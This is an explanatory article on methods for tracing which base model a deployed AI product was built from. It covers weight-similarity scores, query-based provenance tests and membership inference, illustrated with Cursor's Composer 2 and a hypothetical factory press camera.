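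According to a Cursor employee, about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5's. That is far above the one-third threshold in the EU's guidelines, so in Europe Cursor would probably have to publish a training-data summary that names Kimi K2.5.

The origin of Composer 2 mattered again in November, when Cursor told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that the May release, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi K2.5 files. Customers that wanted to avoid Chinese models could check both products only because somebody had noticed the references in March.

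Composer 2 was an easy case because it was new, many of its users were programmers, and Cursor had a reputation to protect. A regulator could also have asked Cursor or Fireworks about the base model. For an older product whose vendor is silent or no longer exists, identifying the base model depends on whether the investigator can get the model file or can only send inputs to the product and read its outputs.

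### With the model file

An investigator who has the model file can start with checks that take minutes. If the file's hash matches a published model's, the two files are identical. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that any change to the weights changes the hash, so a hash can't link a fine-tuned model to its base. Names and notes stored with the file are useful only if whoever distributed it was honest and careful. A watermark, a hidden signal that a developer builds into a model, must be added before release, so this check won't work for most older models.

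Comparing the models' weights works better. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little. Separately trained models start from different random weights, and their weights stay unrelated even if the models share the same design and training data.

Thakur and Khoury turn this into a score. Their method applies to models built as a chain of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the signal passing through it. In each block, one matrix of weights (W_in) reads the signal and another (W_out) writes the correction. Their product, M = W_out × W_in, has a pattern along its diagonal that appears in independently trained models too, so the method removes it:

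R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the width of the signal and I is the identity matrix. The score is the similarity between the two models' remainders, R, averaged over all blocks. It is close to 1 for models with a common ancestor and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta.

| Model compared with Llama-2 7B | Relationship | Score |
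|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuned from it | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Fine-tuned from it | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Derived from it, with extensive further training | 0.336 |
| Seven models of the same design | Trained independently | 0.0004 or less |

The score also stayed high after compression. In tests on smaller language models, storing the weights with fewer digits left it at 0.999, and deleting up to 70% of the weights left it at 0.855 or more. A distilled model, which learns to copy another model's answers but starts from fresh weights, scored only 0.002. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a product is free of another model's faults, because a distilled model may have learned some of them from that model's answers.

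The investigator needs both models' files, and the models must have the same number of blocks and the same width. Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at the highest score among unrelated models, so confidence depends on how many unrelated models are available. With seven, the formal guarantee is only that an unrelated model would pass by chance at most one time in eight. The gap between 0.0004 and 0.336 is much stronger evidence than that guarantee. For a rare design, there might be no unrelated models to compare.

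The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-chat would probably score highly against each other, although neither comes from the other. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, MoTHer, that arranges a collection of models into a family tree. MoTHer links models whose weights are close and uses the shape of the weights' distribution to decide which is the parent. If a product's delivery date is known, the models' release dates can settle part of the question more simply.

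### With queries only

Many products run their model on the vendor's server or inside a locked device, so a customer can only send inputs and read the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The investigator gives the suspect model and a possible parent the same unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", and counts how often both choose the same next token. The investigator then compares the suspect in the same way with control models that are not its ancestors. The test reports a match only if the possible parent agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

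Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of public models. The first had 10 base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 models derived from them. The second had 57 smaller and more varied base models and 383 derived ones. In the table, precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

| Prompts per model | First collection: precision | First collection: recall | Second collection: precision | Second collection: recall |
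|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Using more prompts raises the test's recall but lowers its precision, which is unusual for a statistical test. With few prompts, the test detects only strong similarities, which usually come from derivation. Adding prompts lets it also detect weaker similarities between models that are alike but not related by derivation.

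An invented example shows how strong the statistical evidence can look. A customer suspects that the chatbot in its machines comes from a public model, so it sends the same 1,000 prompts to the chatbot, the public model and several unrelated models. The unrelated models agree with the chatbot on 55% of the prompts, and the suspected parent agrees on 70%. If 55% is the true rate for unrelated models, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 15-point gap is then about 9.5 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. If the 55% is itself measured from 1,000 prompts, as in Nikolić and colleagues' test, the standard error rises to about 2.2 points and the gap falls to 6.9 standard errors, which is still far too large to attribute to chance.

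But the calculation only rules out agreement by luck. In the second collection, pairs of separately trained base models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, and the most similar pairs agreed on 64%. One of those most similar pairs came from two different companies, OpenAI and Nvidia. Suppose the customer's controls all agree with the chatbot on 33% of prompts, and the suspected parent is an unrelated model that happens to agree on 64%. The gap is almost 14 standard errors, so the customer would wrongly conclude that the chatbot was built on that model.

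Good controls matter more than extra prompts because they prevent false matches. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the first collection and below 10% on the second. A customer testing a coding assistant should therefore include other coding models among the controls.

Two models can look related because they were trained on the same data, even if neither was built from the other. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared 32 models by the words each gave the highest probability after 250 fixed prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained separately on identical data overlapped by 0.48, fine-tuned models and their own base models by 0.39, and models with no documented relationship by 0.22.

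### When the product has its own instructions

A deployed chatbot usually puts each question into a fixed format and adds the vendor's instructions, both of which can change the next word it produces even when the underlying model is the same. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, tested several methods that rely only on querying the models. They used 770 pairs of models, giving each model its recommended prompt format. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would be wrongly identified as related, the next-word test detected 19% of related pairs.

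Stemma tests for a shared base model with 40 multiple-choice questions. It selects questions that the suspected base model consistently gets wrong, choosing an answer that unrelated models rarely choose. If the product gives the same wrong answers, the two are probably related, just as identical mistakes on two exam papers suggest copying. Because each reply is one of a few options, differences in wording matter much less than they would in open-ended replies. Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false alarm rate, and 93.5% in a second test that included different instructions and settings. The investigator needs detailed access to the suspected base model but only ordinary replies from the product.

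A 1% false-alarm rate still causes trouble if a regulator screens a whole market. Suppose 50 of 1,000 products are built on a faulty base model. Stemma would find about 44 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. If only 10 products are built on it, Stemma would find about nine and still wrongly flag about 10, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the sole basis for enforcement. A score is better used as a reason to ask the vendor, which was enough to get an answer from Cursor.

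### Testing many candidates

A customer often doesn't know which base model to suspect and has to test dozens. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, 50 comparisons give a 39% chance of at least one. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each comparison. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 50 candidates, each match must reach about 3.1 standard errors, instead of the 1.6 needed for a single comparison. The 9.5 in the invented example is well above this threshold, so false matches by chance are a manageable problem.

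Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, judge the candidates together. Their procedure checks whether the closest candidate stands out from the rest, adds it to a list of probable ancestors if it does, and repeats the check until no remaining candidate stands out. Because the list can hold several models, the procedure suits models that descend from a chain of earlier ones. In tests built from 455 public models, they gave the procedure 50 candidates, including two true ancestors. It found both in 96% of cases, with lists averaging 2.1 models. As the number of candidates grew, older methods, which judge each candidate separately, more often reported a parent for models that had none.

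Qiu and colleagues used 100,000 prompts for each model. That costs little when investigators can run the model themselves, but it may be expensive on a vendor's paid service. Their guarantee also covers only ancestors on the list of candidates. If the true base is missing from the list, its nearest relative may be wrongly identified as the base.

Wu and colleagues tried to identify the base of five models that DeepSeek had made from other developers' public models. The true base was among the top two candidates in all five cases but ranked first only once. When they removed the true base from the list, another model from its developer ranked first every time. A customer can use such a result to decide which developer to ask about, but it isn't strong enough evidence to enter the top candidate in a component list as fact.

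### Heavy retraining and small vision models

The tests get weaker as developers change a model more. CodeLlama's score of 0.336 was still far above those of unrelated models, but two thirds of the signal had gone. Composer 2 also had long further training on code, and its customers use it through Cursor's software, so an outsider would have had to rely on queries. After that much retraining, a negative result would have meant little. The references to Kimi were probably better evidence than any of these tests could have provided.

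Retraining also makes it less certain which of the base model's faults remain. A weakness in how Kimi K2.5 handles a certain kind of instruction might have disappeared during Cursor's training or survived it, and investigators can't tell which from the share of computing power. Even after identifying the base model, they have to test the product for the fault.

Nearly all this evidence comes from language models, and much of it doesn't apply to a small vision model in a machine. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of possible next words, so agreement between two models is evidence that they share a base model. A safety camera only decides whether to stop the press. Two unrelated cameras that are each right on 98% of pictures, and make their mistakes independently, agree on about 96% (0.98² + 0.02²). Two cameras with the same base model could hardly agree much more often.

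Researchers have tried to get around this with difficult inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that choose pictures close to the line between two answers and check whether the suspect model puts them on the same side as the possible base model does. Thakur and Khoury tested one such method on small networks, and it ranked a derived model above an unrelated one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods also need both models to give the same kinds of answers. If a subcontractor turned a model that names everyday objects into one that detects hands, their answers can't be compared directly.

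Makers of small devices also compress models to fit cheap chips. Wu and colleagues found that a language model's most likely words overlapped by 0.92 with those of its copy at 8 bits per weight, but by only 0.82 to 0.85 at 4 bits. The two most similar different models in their collection reached 0.81, so at 4 bits a copy is barely distinguishable from a different but similar model. *SIF* (2026) tested a fingerprint deliberately added to a model that reads both pictures and text. About 89% of the fingerprint's responses survived 8-bit compression, and 49% survived 4-bit. That model has 7 billion parameters, many times more than a typical factory camera's, so the figures are only a rough guide. The weight comparison held up much better in Thakur and Khoury's tests, which is another reason to get the file.

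### Why fine-tuning data are harder to recover

An investigator can try to identify a base model by comparing the product with published models. Fine-tuning data are usually private, so the investigator has no candidate datasets to compare. The weights combine many small adjustments, and many different sets of pictures could have produced similar weights.

The main technique is membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular item was in the training set. A model often handles items it was trained on slightly better than new ones, for example by being more confident about them. Deciding how large a difference counts as evidence can take a lot of computing, because it may require training further models with and without the item, as Nikolić and colleagues note. The investigator also needs to have the item already, because the technique can't list what was in the training set.

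Ogawa and colleagues tested an easier version of the problem. They built 25 small families of language models by fine-tuning three base models on up to seven known tasks, then tried to reconstruct which models descended from which. A model trained on a task gives higher probabilities to the right answers in that task's examples, and its descendants inherit this. With the actual training examples, the method identified the right parent for 74% of models, compared with 12% to 17% for guessing, so fine-tuning leaves a measurable trace. But the researchers could read the models' probabilities, knew every possible task, and had every model in the family. Someone with a single old camera would not know the possible tasks or have the related models.

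Membership inference is more useful for a group of items than for one. Suppose a factory kept copies of 200 pictures that it may have given to the press camera's subcontractor, and a test flags 60% of pictures that were in the training set and 40% of those that were not. A flag on a single picture is weak evidence, because it raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Across all 200, the test should flag about 120 if the pictures were in the training set and about 80, give or take 7, if they were not. A count of 118 would be strong evidence that the subcontractor used them.

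The 40% would have to come from similar pictures that the factory never handed over, because the model might simply do better in that factory's lighting. Even then, the manufacturer would learn only that this factory's pictures were in the set. It wouldn't know how many other pictures the set contained, or whether any of those showed a gloved hand.

### What public model pages record

Identifying a base model also depends on the records of public models, since a match is less useful if nobody knows what the matching model came from. On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the model it started from. Ogawa and colleagues point out that this field is optional and self-reported, and that the site cannot verify it. A publisher can forget to fill it in, and someone else can upload a copy of the model without it. Wu and colleagues add that disclosures about training data are often incomplete, and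 Erfan and colleagues found the same on Hugging Face.

There is less evidence on how often the base-model field is blank. When Nikolić and colleagues built their second collection from the site's most popular small models, some publishers had not declared a parent, so they inferred one from the model's name, its description or the similarity of its weights. They don't report how many of the 383 relationships they had to infer. They treated another 148 models as independent because they could find no clear parent.

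These gaps also affect the accuracy figures. If one of the 148 "independent" models has an undeclared parent and the test finds it, that counts as an error, so true precision could be higher than reported. True recall could be lower, because a parent that researchers can recognise from similar weights is probably easy for the test to find. Qiu and colleagues avoided some of this by dropping models with no declared parent, so their collection is better documented than the site as a whole.

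### Examining the press camera

The factory that owns the 2021 press camera can hold objects in front of the lens and see whether the press stops, but this would almost certainly not identify the base model. A regulator could learn much more if it had the power to demand the firmware. The manufacturer already has the firmware, which includes the weights, so it could take the steps in the table.

| Step | What it might reveal | What could defeat it |
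|---|---|---|
| Search the firmware for leftover text | The name of a model or a training tool | The subcontractor's software removed the names |
| Read the number and size of the layers | The model's design, and so a shortlist of public models | Many public models share a popular design |
| Drop models released after the delivery date | A shorter list | Publishers may have changed or removed the dates |
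| Compare the first few layers number by number | An exact match, if the subcontractor left those layers alone | Compression changed the numbers |
| Score the similarity of all the weights | The most probable ancestor | The original file is no longer available, or the method doesn't suit the design |

The first step takes the least effort, and it resembles the search that exposed Composer 2 and the scanning of ordinary programs for library names. The last step is less certain for a camera than for a chatbot, because Thakur and Khoury found the diagonal pattern in vision models but tested the ancestry score only on small general networks and language models. The manufacturer should try the score on a few vision models whose history it knows before relying on it.

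Suppose 12 public models share the camera's design and nine of them came out before the delivery. One scores 0.91 against the camera's weights, a second that was fine-tuned from the first scores 0.88, and the other seven score below 0.01. The manufacturer can be confident about the family but not about which of the two models the subcontractor downloaded. This hardly matters for a flaw in the older model, since the newer one probably inherited it. But if the flaw entered during the newer model's fine-tuning, the manufacturer has to test the camera.

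The component list should name the older model as the probable base and the newer one as the alternative, along with the method, scores and date. Listing the older model as if it came from the subcontractor's records would hide the uncertainty from anyone who later relies on the list. The subcontractor's training pictures should still be marked "unknown", because none of these steps would recover them.

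The work might take an engineer a few days. The manufacturer should also keep copies of the nine public models, because their publishers can withdraw them at any time, and then nobody could repeat the comparison.
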